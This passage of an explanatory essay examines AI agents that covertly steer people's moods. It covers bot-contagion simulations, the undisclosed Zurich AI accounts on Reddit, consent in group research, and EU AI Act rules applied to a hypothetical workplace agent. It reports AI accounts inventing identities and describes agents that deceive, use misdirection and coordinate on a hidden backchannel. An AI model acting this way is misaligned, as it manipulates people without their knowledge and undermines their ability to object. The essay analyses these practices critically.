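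The bot's influence spreads because users pass on the mood they pick up. Its cheerful messages raise H, which tips some users from slightly negative to slightly positive, and their own messages then raise H further. Without a bot, positive and negative messages stayed roughly in balance. To measure the bot's effect, Tadić and Šuvakov counted only the users' messages. They subtracted the number of negative messages from the number of positive ones and divided by the total of the two. This score averaged about +0.81 with the joy bot, which means about 90 per cent of users' emotional messages were positive. With the misery bot it averaged about −0.71, which means about 86 per cent were negative. When a bot switched between joy and misery every three days, the channel's mood switched too. The swings were smaller at q = 0.1, which gives the channel's general tone less weight.

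Tadić and Šuvakov conclude that the mechanisms "guarantee reliable effects" of bots, but this holds only in the simulation, where the equation moves users towards the emotions they read. The model can show how far a bot's mood would spread if people responded this way, but not whether they do. It also leaves out most of what might protect a real group, such as members suspecting that one of them is a bot or getting irritated by its repeated cheerful messages. Nobody had measured q, c and γ for real people, so the researchers chose values that let moods cover the full range.

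They also report that joy was slightly more effective than misery, but the equation favours this result, so it is not evidence about people. Because of the term with c, the same push has up to 19 per cent more effect on a cheerful user and up to 19 per cent less on a gloomy one. If 85 per cent of the messages in the worked example were negative, the user's mood would level off at −0.34, compared with +0.42 if 85 per cent were positive.

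### Ninety-one people and three bots

A year later, the same group of researchers reported an experiment with real users in *The Dynamics of Emotional Chats with Bots* (Tadić, Gligorijević and colleagues, 2014). Each of the 91 participants chatted by text with three versions of a bot, in random order and for seven minutes each. The positive version was polite and supportive, the negative one was confrontational, and the neutral one was businesslike and ignored displays of emotion. Participants knew they were talking to a machine.

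After each chat, participants rated how much they agreed with statements such as that they had noticed a positive emotional change in themselves. The ratings of emotional change differed most between the versions of the bot, and in the expected direction. Participants also wrote more positive words to the positive bot and more angry words to the negative bot, though they replied equally fast and wrote about as much to each.

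This is some of the little direct evidence that people can notice a machine changing their mood. Noticing was easy in this study because participants had read the statements before the first chat, so they knew to watch for a change, and they could compare a friendly bot with a hostile one. The study measured how people felt only through these ratings, so it can't show whether anyone's mood changed without their noticing.

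Every participant chatted alone, so the experiment did not test contagion in a group. To study that, Tadić and colleagues returned to simulation. They took the sequences of emotions the bots had expressed in the experiment and sent them to 91 simulated users in a larger network, while the bot stayed neutral towards everyone else. The network as a whole slowly drifted towards the bot's mood. This spread followed from much the same equations as before, whereas the effect on individuals was observed in real people.

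### Whether several agents influence people more than one

Koch and colleagues assume that agents are more effective when they coordinate. No published experiment seems to have compared how coordinated and uncoordinated agents affect the mood of a human group. There is some evidence on the simpler question of whether the number of agents matters.

NUS Computing's *When AI Talks in Groups* (2025) describes an experiment at the National University of Singapore. Ninety-four people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games by text with one, three or five agents they knew were AI. The agents agreed with each person on one topic and disagreed on the other. They used the same arguments regardless of how many agents there were, so any difference came from the number of agents.

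When the agents disagreed with people, three agents changed people's opinions more than one did. Five were less persuasive than three, and some people moved further away from the agents' position. The researchers attribute this to reactance, the urge to resist when your freedom to decide seems threatened. When the agents agreed with people, larger groups of agents made people more convinced of their existing views.

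The share of people who reported pressure to fit in rose from 3 per cent with one agent to 12 per cent with three and 20 per cent with five. If the three groups were about the same size, those figures represent roughly one, four and six people, too few to be sure of the trend. Some participants said they felt "ganged up on", so people can notice when several agents all push in the same direction. Agents with a backchannel could avoid being noticed by taking turns or varying their tone, and the group would then lose that warning.

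The Singapore experiment was about opinions, and agents that offer comfort may not provoke the same resistance. *From Dyads to Groups* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people rated emotional support as more helpful when it came from a group of AI agents than from one, apparently because they felt more connected to the group. The size of the group made little difference. But people can find support helpful without feeling better, and the agents in these experiments offered it openly, in a chat set up for that purpose.

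Yan and colleagues' study of undisclosed AI teammates provides a weaker comparison. Two contrarian agents seemed to lower psychological safety more than one did, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference. The second agent also replaced the only other human on the team, so even a clear difference could have come from losing an ally.

The best evidence that it matters how many members influence a group's emotions comes from an experiment without AI agents. In *Emotion regulation contagion drives reduction in negative intergroup emotions* (2025), 2,659 Israelis in groups of six responded to upsetting political material and shared their responses in real time. Beforehand, the researchers taught some members of each group to reinterpret events to make them less upsetting. The more members were trained, the weaker the untrained members' negative emotions were. The change in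 the group became reliable when more than 40 per cent had been trained, which means at least three people in a group of six.

If AI agents had as much influence as trained people, a manager would have to add five of them to the seven coworkers in the warehouse chat to pass that mark. Agents may have less influence, since the trained members were real people reacting to the same events as everyone else, but they can also post far more often than a person. Nobody knows how these differences balance out. In their abstract, Koch and colleagues seemed to promise the experiment that would settle this.

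### Moods among machines

Researchers can test a network of agents much more cheaply if they leave out the people. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* did so with a simulated crowd. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another, opened in January 2026. If a gloomy post there sets off a run of gloomy replies, the site may look like a large natural experiment in emotional contagion.

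A wave of gloom among AI agents on Moltbook would be poor evidence about people. A language model produces text that fits the text before it, so an angry thread makes an angry reply more likely whether or not there is any feeling behind it. A human user's words are at least a rough sign of a mood that a researcher can check with a private questionnaire, but an AI agent's answers to a questionnaire are only more text of the same kind. Many agents also run on the same few models and may react alike, while human coworkers would react differently from one another. The agents' owners can also tell them what to post, so the gloom may have started with those instructions.

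People's moods also depend on things that never appear in a chat. Dana may be tired or remember the last two changes, she can stop reading whenever she likes, and she has to live with the rota after she closes the app. A simulated employee has only the circumstances its designer writes into it, so its response to Robin's joke partly reflects the designer's guess about how people respond.

AI-only experiments are more useful for studying the agents themselves, including those that communicate on a backchannel. Suppose one agent misreads a dry joke as anger and passes that reading to the others. They might all begin to soothe a group that was content, then treat each other's soothing messages as further signs of trouble. A test without people could reveal this fault before the system reached a real chat, but it couldn't show how people in the chat would feel about being soothed.

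## Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit and who can consent for a group

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, without telling anyone there. The experiment aimed to change opinions, not moods, and the researchers did not measure how anyone felt. It is relevant here because the AI accounts operated undisclosed in a real community for four months. It also started an argument about whether a community, and not only its individual members, has to consent to such an experiment.

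### Sixteen drafts for every reply

People post opinions on r/changemyview to have them challenged, and they award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The researchers describe their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). For each suitable post, language models wrote 16 replies. Another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a delay of about 15 minutes. The researchers say one of them checked every comment for harmful content.

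They assigned posts at random to three kinds of AI reply and compared the results with ordinary human replies.

| Kind of reply | What the AI had to work with | Replies that earned a delta (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17 | 12 to 23 |
| Personalised | The post and guesses about the poster | 18 | 13 to 25 |
| Community-aligned | Training on earlier replies that had earned deltas | 9 | 5 to 14 |
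| Human | – | 3 | 2 to 3 |

The exact rates are doubtful because the researchers had to discard 583 of the 1,061 posts after they were deleted. But discarding them probably doesn't explain the AI's advantage. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, a rate of 7.7 per cent even with nothing discarded.

For the personalised replies, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. This was the most intrusive part of the experiment, and it made no detectable difference to persuasion. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers falsely told the model in its instructions that users "have provided informed consent".

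The accounts also invented personal histories. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify the 1,532 comments in an archive that the forum's moderators later released. In 43 per cent, the account claimed an identity or experience of its own. About a fifth relied on an emotional reaction instead of reasoning. That last figure is the closest the experiment comes to evidence about mood, but it describes the comments rather than their readers.

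### Ethics review and consequences

The study was one of four on whether AI could reduce political polarisation that the researchers submitted to a university ethics committee in April 2024. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, so the researchers disregarded the last point, which they could do because the committee's assessments are only recommendations. The moderators say the researchers also switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

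On 17 March 2025, after the experiment ended, the researchers wrote to ask the moderators to let them debrief the forum. The moderators instead complained to the university. The university investigated and gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but considered the risks "minimal" and said that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. On 26 April the moderators told members about the experiment in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), withholding only the researchers' names.

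Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The researchers then dropped their plans to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they later apologised and stopped using the data. One of them wrote to a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats. The university promised stricter review, including coordination with online communities before future experiments.

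### What anyone noticed at the time

The researchers started with 34 accounts, and within two weeks Reddit had hidden the posts of 21 of them from other users, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). The other 13 kept posting, together adding roughly 10 to 15 comments a day to a forum that receives about 7,000 daily.

A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward, which fits the count of 21 out of 34. But Reddit had caught them only as fake accounts, and Lee wrote that neither the company nor the moderators had known about the research. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, ask why the other 13 accounts were not caught, which Reddit has not explained.

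The researchers write in their draft that users "never raised concerns" that an AI had written the comments. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers never asked users and the forum's rules may have kept people quiet. In their announcement, the moderators reassured members that Rule 3 would not stop them from discussing these fake accounts, so members evidently thought it risky to call someone a bot in public. Still, participants in laboratory studies could hardly tell AI teammates from people even when asked directly, so most readers probably suspected nothing.

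Posters who awarded a delta knew that their opinion had changed and which comment had changed it. They also knew that the commenter wanted to change it, since that is the forum's purpose. They did not know that the commenter was a machine with an invented past, arguing with them for an experiment. People in the warehouse chat are worse off in one respect, because none of them asked Robin to cheer them up.

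The experiment became public only because the researchers disclosed it. Someone running the same accounts to win an election would have had strong reason to keep them secret.

### Whether the study needed secrecy

The researchers told the forum that "an unaware setting was necessary". Earlier experiments had mostly used paid volunteers who knew someone was observing them. A political manipulator wouldn't ask for consent, so the researchers thought only a secret test could show what such a person might achieve. They considered the question important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules.

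The moderators answered that they would have refused, and that the researchers could have learned much the same without experimenting on people who hadn't agreed. OpenAI, for example, had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. One moderator told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

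They also objected on behalf of the forum, writing that such experiments "impact communities, not just individuals". Sara Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell University laboratory on online communities, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could work without that trust. Losing it could harm even members who never read any of the AI comments. In The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), Casey Fiesler, who studies the ethics of online research, says that people had been upset about Facebook's experiment too, but this one "felt a lot more personal".

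The researchers are right that people who know about an experiment may be more guarded, but they could have asked for consent without revealing which replies came from a machine. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants agreed to take part in a study and then talked by text with either a person or an AI, without knowing which. On Reddit, posters could have ticked a box agreeing that some of their replies might come from an AI. AI and human replies might both have earned fewer deltas, but the comparison between them would have remained fair because posters would have been equally suspicious of every reply. A secret experiment can estimate how AI persuades people who suspect nothing. That estimate is worth having, but an experiment that lost more than half of its posts could not produce a good one.

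### Nine who agree and one who refuses

A tick box works for opinions on a forum because each discussion belongs to the person who started it, but a group's mood is harder to divide among its members. Suppose Priya's team of ten considers adding an agent like Robin to its channel. Nine people agree and Marcus refuses. The company can hide the agent's messages from him and stop it from analysing his, but he will still read messages from colleagues the agent has cheered up, and sit next to them. If moods are contagious, no setting can keep the agent from affecting his.

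How much Marcus's refusal protects him depends on how much of his colleagues' mood he catches. In the Israeli experiment on calming upset groups, the effect became reliable once more than 40 per cent of members had been trained, and the agent would target 90 per cent of Marcus's team. Even so, he might catch very little. If the agent raised his colleagues' moods by 0.2 standard deviations and he caught a quarter of that, his own would rise by 0.05.

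Marcus's colleagues could reply that he has no claim on their moods. If all nine took up running, he would also be among more cheerful people, and nobody would think they needed his permission. So there is no general right to meet other people in the mood they would otherwise have been in. But the runners would not be trying to change Marcus. An agent instructed to lift the team's mood succeeds partly by making him more cheerful, and it can do that through people he trusts.

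### How medicine handles whole communities

Medical researchers face a similar problem in cluster randomised trials, which randomly assign whole groups, such as hospitals, schools or towns, to a treatment. An anti-smoking advertising campaign reaches everyone in town, including people who would have refused to take part. *Ethical and policy issues in cluster randomized trials*, a 2009 paper from a Canadian project on such trials, raised the question of what to do if a treatment will affect every member of a group and at least one declines.

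The project produced 15 recommendations, which Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials*, set out. The third narrows down who has to be asked. A person is a research participant if at least one of these is true:

1. The researchers intend the treatment for that person.
2. The researchers directly target that person by manipulating their environment.
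3. The researchers interact with that person to collect data about them.
4. The researchers obtain identifiable private information about that person.

The patients of a doctor who receives extra training are therefore not participants, although the training may affect them. By the same test, Marcus is a participant if the agent targets the mood of the whole channel, even if he never sees its messages. If his colleagues use private assistants only to improve their own moods, he is a bystander like the patients. But Weijer and colleagues think the patients are safe because the doctor still has a duty to act in their interests, and Marcus's colleagues have no such duty to him.

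Participants must give informed consent unless an ethics committee waives it. The committee may do so only if the research isn't feasible otherwise and the risk is minimal, two conditions that the Common Rule also sets. When researchers worry that informing people would bias the results, Weijer and colleagues recommend withholding some information, such as which treatment each participant is getting, rather than skipping consent. The Zurich researchers could have done this.

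When a trial treats a team of health professionals as a unit, a committee may waive their consent because no single member can meaningfully refuse. This ground for a waiver is troubling because Marcus's inability to escape the agent would become a reason not to ask him. His main protection would then be the minimal-risk condition, which is hard to apply to mood steering. In the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, hiding hostile posts worsened anxiety and depression, though it too sounds harmless.

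A gatekeeper is someone who can speak for a group's interests, such as the head of a school. Gatekeepers may allow or refuse a trial in their group if their position gives them that authority and the members recognise it, but they cannot consent for the members. Consenting for someone else makes sense when that person can't decide and the other knows their values well. School staff can decide for themselves, and the head doesn't know their values well. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a 2025 guideline, repeats the warning not to confuse a gatekeeper's permission with participants' consent. Where a trial could substantially affect the group, researchers should also consult its members, though they need not follow the members' advice.

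*Informed Consent in Pragmatic Trials*, a survey of trials published from 2014 to 2019, found that when researchers gave reasons for not obtaining consent, those reasons fell short of the international minimum criteria.

### Can moderators speak for a forum?

Moderators write and enforce a forum's rules, and people who join accept those rules, so moderators make fairly good gatekeepers. The moderators of r/changemyview were entitled to refuse the Zurich experiment. Even if they had agreed to it, the researchers would still have needed the posters' consent.

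Nobody elected the moderators, however, and their refusal would have denied millions of people research on a danger they already face. This objection is serious, and it applies beyond Reddit. Experienced researchers interviewed for *Researchers’ perceptions of ethical challenges in cluster randomized trials* also had trouble finding anyone with legitimate authority over a town or a social group. But mistakenly allowing a study exposes members to something they didn't choose when they joined the forum, which mistakenly refusing one does not. Moderators can also make mistakes less likely by consulting members publicly about a proposal, and Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines may need to include this.

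Asking every member to agree would not work on a large forum. If each person independently has a 95 per cent chance of saying yes, the chance that everyone does is

0.95^10 ≈ 60 per cent for 10 people

0.95^100 ≈ 0.6 per cent for 100 people

and practically zero for 3.8 million. An agent meant to lift the mood of r/changemyview would therefore have to operate without some members' consent or stay within labelled discussions that people could choose to enter. The label would not stop a mood from following them out, but it would at least let the others keep their distance.

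### Can an employer speak for its staff?

An employer has clearer authority over a group than a moderator does, but only over its work. *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* describes the FIRST trial, in which researchers assigned 117 American surgical training programmes to standard or more flexible working hours. The programme directors agreed, but nobody asked the trainee surgeons for consent, because everyone in a programme had to follow the same schedule. Several commentators objected. A director can judge whether a hospital would cope with longer shifts, but that doesn't mean the trainees are willing to work them.

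The warehouse manager is a worse gatekeeper because it is in the manager's interest to keep Dana quiet about the rota. For cases like hers, Weijer and colleagues recommend that researchers ask for consent without bosses present and don't tell them who refused. Hiding a refusal is nearly impossible in a chat of seven people, since everyone would see that Robin never answers Dana.

Employers could point out that they already choose the lighting, music and shifts, all of which affect people's moods, and that staff accept this when they take the job. That argument justifies many influences on mood. If the manager had told everyone what Robin was for, its thanks for covering a shift would differ little from the manager's own. But staff can't complain about steering they don't know about, as they can about lighting they can see. An agent that soothes complaints also weakens their usual means of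 resisting whatever else the employer decides.

The Ottawa rules might not apply to the warehouse. They cover research, meaning systematic investigation designed to produce general knowledge, and a manager who just wants a more pleasant chat isn't doing research. *Revising ethical guidance for the evaluation of programmes and interventions* calls the rules a "remarkably poor fit" even for studies of programmes that someone else has decided to introduce, partly because they require researchers to justify a choice they didn't make. A university that wanted to test Robin would need an ethics committee's approval, while the manager can switch it on without asking one, much as Facebook could change its feed.

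### Can a majority speak for a family?

Parents can decide for young children, but no adult in a family has the authority to decide for the other adults. Suppose six siblings share a chat about looking after their mother. Five want to add an AI agent that calms arguments, but Nadia, who does most of the caring and complains the most, refuses. Asking six people is easy, so an ethics committee would have no grounds to waive the consent requirement. The siblings might use a majority vote for a decision they have to make together, such as which care home to choose, but they don't have to have an agent. The five also aren't impartial, since Nadia is complaining about work that they aren't doing.

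Her veto looks much less reasonable if she spends every evening insulting the others, because she could then keep five people miserable just by saying no. Requiring unanimity always favours whoever prefers things as they are, and sometimes that is the person causing the trouble.

The five could also open a second chat that includes the agent and keep the first, without the agent, for decisions about their mother. Nadia would still meet them at their mother's house in whatever mood the agent had left them. Her position would then be like Marcus's among the runners, as long as nobody had told the agent to influence her through them.

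## European Union rules applied to a mood-steering agent

Suppose the warehouse is in Rotterdam and Robin is now a little more systematic. It reads every message in the group chat, estimates each person's mood and the group's, and posts something encouraging when the mood drops. The Ottawa rules might not cover a manager who only wants a pleasant chat, but the European Union's AI Act does. Article 5 of the Act bans some uses of AI, and Article 50 requires companies to tell people about others.

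The Act places duties on providers, who develop an AI system or have it developed and supply it under their own name, and on deployers, who use it in their work. The software firm that sells Robin is a provider, and the warehouse company is a deployer. If it had built Robin itself, it would be both.

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets Article 5 of the AI Act. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

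### Four conditions for banned manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulation by an AI system if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group.
3. It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
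4. The result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique through the behaviour to the harm.

Robin might meet the first condition. The Commission's typical subliminal techniques are images shown too briefly to see and sounds masked by other sounds, whereas anyone in the chat can read Robin's jokes. But its list also includes misdirection, which means drawing attention to one thing so that people overlook another. Robin's joke about the rota, after which the talk turned to food, could be a mild case. The Commission also gives an example of manipulation through mood, in which background sounds or images make people anxious enough to behave in a seriously harmful way. Nobody has to intend the manipulation, because a system can learn it in training. As for deception, Tom believes that Robin is a man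 at the other site. A visible AI label would reduce that problem, though the Commission warns that a labelled chatbot can still deceive.

A change of mood alone does not meet the second condition. If Robin makes Ines more cheerful on the bus and she does nothing differently, it has not distorted her behaviour, even if it worked secretly. The mood change does not meet the third condition either, because she has made no decision.

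Dana's case is harder because she stopped pressing for a fixed schedule. The Commission says that an informed decision includes understanding how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour, and Dana didn't know that Robin was trying to affect hers. A regulator would only have to prove that Robin was likely to impair her ability to make an informed decision, or capable of doing so, not that she would otherwise have kept complaining. But the impairment must be substantial, and regulators normally judge it by the effect on an average member of the group. Mood shifts as small as those in most of the experiments would rarely qualify.

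In any case, Robin probably would not meet the fourth condition, which requires significant harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Short-lived effects usually aren't significant unless they happen often. Losing one argument about a rota is not significant harm, but a year of unpredictable shifts might be, if Robin had kept using jokes to change the subject. If Dana had complained about a forklift with bad brakes, and Robin's cheerfulness had kept everyone from reporting it, someone could get hurt, and Robin might then meet all four conditions.

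The guidelines also give examples of permitted influence, including a music service that infers its users' emotions and picks songs to match while avoiding too many depressing ones, and a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission considers neither likely to cause significant harm, so Article 5(1)(a) allows an AI to influence people without their noticing if the consequences are mild.

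Fines for breaking Article 5 can reach €35 million or, for companies, 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission gives the size of the fines as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly. It also distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about the system's objectives and leaves people free to choose. Telling staff what Robin is for would therefore help the company avoid breaking the ban, but Article 5 imposes no general duty to do so.

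### Reading emotions at work

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer a person's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if no one is harmed. The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, so the ban covers warehouses, virtual spaces, contractors and job applicants. Robin infers that Dana is angry from what she writes in a work chat, so on a plain reading Robin is illegal.

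The Commission reads the ban in Article 5(1)(f) as limited to inferences from biometric data, which come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice or gait. The limit comes from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system" as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Article 5(1)(f) does not use that term or mention biometric data, but the Commission applies the limit to keep the ban consistent with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition.

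The ban therefore covers software that infers emotions from the way someone types, because typing rhythm is biometric, but not software that infers them from the content of a text. Robin may infer from Dana's messages that she is furious, but may not use her typing rhythm to do so.

A court could disagree, since the legislators did not use their own defined term in the ban. The stated reasons for the ban, an imbalance of power at work and the unreliability of emotion recognition, also apply to text. The imbalance is the same whether an employer analyses voices or messages, and in the studies of Facebook users, counts of emotional words were a poor measure of how the writers felt. A better argument for treating text differently is that people control it more easily. Dana can write "ha, fine" while she is furious, but she might not be able to keep the anger out of her voice.

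If Robin joined the team's video calls and inferred emotions from voices or faces, the ban would apply. The Commission specifically mentions systems that monitor the emotional tone of teams on video calls, even when the aim is to prevent conflict. Estimating only the group's mood might not avoid the ban. The guidelines allow systems that gauge the general noise and mood of a crowd without inferring any individual's emotions, but in a call with seven people, Robin would probably have to analyse each voice to calculate an average. The Commission also makes no exception for averages in its example about teams.

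The exceptions are narrow too, and raising morale fits none of them. An employer may use emotion recognition to assist an employee with autism, but not to look for burnout, depression or general stress. The safety exception protects life and health, so it could cover monitoring the stress of a worker who handles dangerous chemicals, but not monitoring to prevent theft. The employer could not then use the same data to assess that worker's performance. The Act treats fatigue as a physical state, so detecting it does not count as emotion recognition.

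### What people have to be told

Article 50(1) requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), neither a sentence in the terms and conditions nor calling the system an "assistant" is enough. Each person must get the information by their first interaction, so a notice posted before Tom joined the chat would not count if he never saw it. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including complaints handling and conversations where people may be distressed.

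The Commission accepts that no disclosure is needed for internal assistants used by trained employees who know they are using AI, and a company might argue that this covers Robin. But the Commission limits the exception to cases where there is almost no doubt that users know, and Tom has been thinking of Robin as a colleague.

The guidelines also say that AI agents must disclose whom they are acting for. Robin's label might read "AI agent acting for the warehouse management". That would correct Tom's mistake and remind Ines whom Robin works for, but it wouldn't tell either of them that Robin is there to improve their mood.

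Article 50(3) requires deployers of emotion recognition systems to inform the people exposed to them. Robin is not such a system while it reads only text. If it analysed voices at work to recognise emotions, the workplace ban would apply even if the company gave notice. That ban does not protect customers in a shop. The deployer would have to tell them that the system recognises emotions, but the Commission states that the notice need not give the reasons. The rest of Article 50 covers marking AI-generated content and labelling deep fakes and certain texts for the public. Article 50 does not require a company to disclose that an AI is trying to change people's mood.

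Data protection law comes closer, because organisations must tell people why they process their personal data. The warehouse company would have to explain why Robin analyses messages. But this duty applies to the analysis, not to the attempt to cheer people up. An agent could try to lift the group's mood by posting a joke every evening at eight, without processing anyone's messages.

Article 50(1) also covers only direct interaction with an AI. It does not apply to text auto-completion or to tools that help one person write to another, so it gives Marcus no right to know that an assistant softened Priya's message. It does not cover systems that rank a feed either, although the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain their main ranking criteria.

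Researchers don't have to label an AI system they develop solely for scientific research, for example to test whether people can tell an AI from a human. The experiments with undisclosed AI teammates called Kevin and Bob could qualify for this exemption, though research ethics rules would still apply.

### Customers, a teenager and a backchannel

The table shows how the result changes with the facts, following the Commission's interpretation.

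| Version of Robin | Manipulation or exploitation | Inferring emotions at work | Notice under Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads staff messages | Legal unless it distorts decisions and risks significant harm | Legal | Robin is an AI |
| Analyses staff voices | Same test | Illegal, with narrow exceptions | Does not make it legal |
| Reads customers' messages to sell more | Same test, and consumer law also applies | Ban does not apply | Robin is an AI |
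| Analyses customers' voices to sell more | Same test, and consumer law also applies | Ban does not apply | Robin is an AI and recognises emotions |
| Reads messages from a distressed 17-year-old employee | Stricter test if it exploits her age | Legal | Suited to her age, probably with reminders |
| Shares readings of staff messages with other agents | Same test | Legal | Each agent that talks to people is an AI |

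Suppose the company sells garden furniture and has Robin chat with customers to sell more of it. Ordinary advertising is legal, but the Commission considers a company manipulative if it secretly infers people's emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Article 5 still requires significant harm, which an overpriced bench is unlikely to cause. EU consumer law has no such threshold and prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that could lead an average consumer to buy something they otherwise would not have. A customer who overpays for a bench may therefore have better protection than Dana, who only wants Robin to let her complain.

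Suppose a 17-year-old apprentice writes in the staff chat that she can't cope any more, and Robin replies with a joke. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or particular social or economic circumstances, if this materially distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to do significant harm. It does not require proof that the system impaired an informed decision. The Commission counts being under 18 as such a vulnerability, but not loneliness, because anyone can feel lonely. Robin's joke could be badly misjudged without exploiting her age. The case for a breach would be stronger if Robin encouraged the kind of emotional dependence young people are especially prone to, and she came to rely on Robin instead of getting help.

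In the same situation, Robin could recognise the apprentice's distress from her words and alert someone who can help her. If Robin inferred depression from her voice, the Commission would consider that illegal in the workplace, even if the aim was to help.

A group of agents might also exchange readings of people's moods on a hidden backchannel, as in the IBM design. The duty to disclose an AI does not cover exchanges between AI systems whose output is not meant to reach people. Every agent that talks to people must be disclosed as an AI, but the disclosure need not reveal that the agents are following a joint plan. Three agents that pretended to have reached the same opinion independently might be using a deceptive technique. Article 5(1)(a) would prohibit this only if it also distorted people's decisions and was likely to cause significant harm.

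### What applies in December 2026

The bans discussed here have applied since 2 February 2025 and the Article 50 duties since 2 August 2026. Breaking Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment gave providers until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output of generative systems that were already on the market. It also postponed the detailed requirements for high-risk systems. For emotion recognition outside work and education, which counts as high-risk, the new date is 2 December 2027. A shop that analyses its customers' voices for emotion must therefore tell them now, but has until then to meet the high-risk requirements.

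The Omnibus also banned AI systems that produce intimate images or recordings of people without their consent, and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Neither ban concerns mood. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, says both bans start on 2 December 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the amendments rolled back nothing that was already in force.

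Supervision of Robin now depends partly on who made its language model. If one company developed both Robin and the model, the Commission's AI Office would generally supervise that company, and a national authority would supervise the warehouse. If Robin's provider used another company's model, national authorities would normally supervise both the provider and the warehouse. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, but a worker who doesn't know that Robin is an AI is unlikely to do so.

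Authorities have been able to enforce the Article 5 bans since 2 August 2025. About six months later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them. The duties in Article 50 had not yet begun either, so no announced case had tested the Commission's distinction between emotions in text and emotions in a voice.

### Do the rules go too far or leave a gap?

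The ban on inferring emotions at work has no exception for consent. If all seven coworkers wanted software to warn them when their calls were getting tense, their employer still couldn't provide it. Nor could it offer voice analysis that looks for early signs of burnout, even to employees who asked for it. This is a real drawback, but employees may find it hard to refuse an employer's request, and a mistaken reading of someone's voice could damage their career. The Commission allows emotion recognition for training if the results are not shared with those responsible for personnel decisions and don't affect the person's job. A similar exception for tools that employees control would address much of this drawback.

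Companies might also object to large fines that depend on words as vague as "appreciably" and "significant", especially as a system can break the rules without anyone intending it to. However, under the guidelines, incidental manipulation does not count if the provider has taken suitable precautions, and companies are not responsible for harm they could not reasonably foresee. An agent that only tells jokes in a staff chat is very unlikely to lead to a fine under Article 5(1)(a), because of the threshold of significant harm.

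As the Commission interprets the AI Act, an employer may infer workers' moods from their messages and use an AI to change those moods without telling the workers that this is the aim. Each worker is likely to be harmed only slightly, perhaps by becoming a little less inclined to complain. The number of people affected matters when a regulator assesses harm, but the Commission also says that the effects on individuals must always be material and significant. Many small effects therefore don't add up to a violation, even if the staff lose a fixed schedule as a result.

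A duty to disclose every attempt to influence mood would be too broad. It would cover any friendly customer service bot, and people would soon stop reading the notices. A narrower duty could apply to agents instructed to change a group's mood over time, particularly on behalf of an employer or anyone else with power over the group. Disclosing an agent's purpose could achieve more than an AI label, as it did in the experiment on persuasive chatbots.

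The Act lets member states keep or introduce laws that protect employees better, and it allows collective agreements to do the same, so workers don't have to wait for the EU to close the gap. A union at the warehouse could ask for a clause requiring the company to disclose Robin's instructions and get the staff's agreement before switching it on.

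## How steered mood could be detected from records

Message logs show which things happened together, but not which caused which. Robin posts most when people complain, so its busiest days in a year of warehouse chat messages would also be the gloomiest. Someone reading those messages might conclude that Robin's jokes had spoiled everyone's mood. Researchers faced the same problem when they tried to find out whether happiness spreads between friends.

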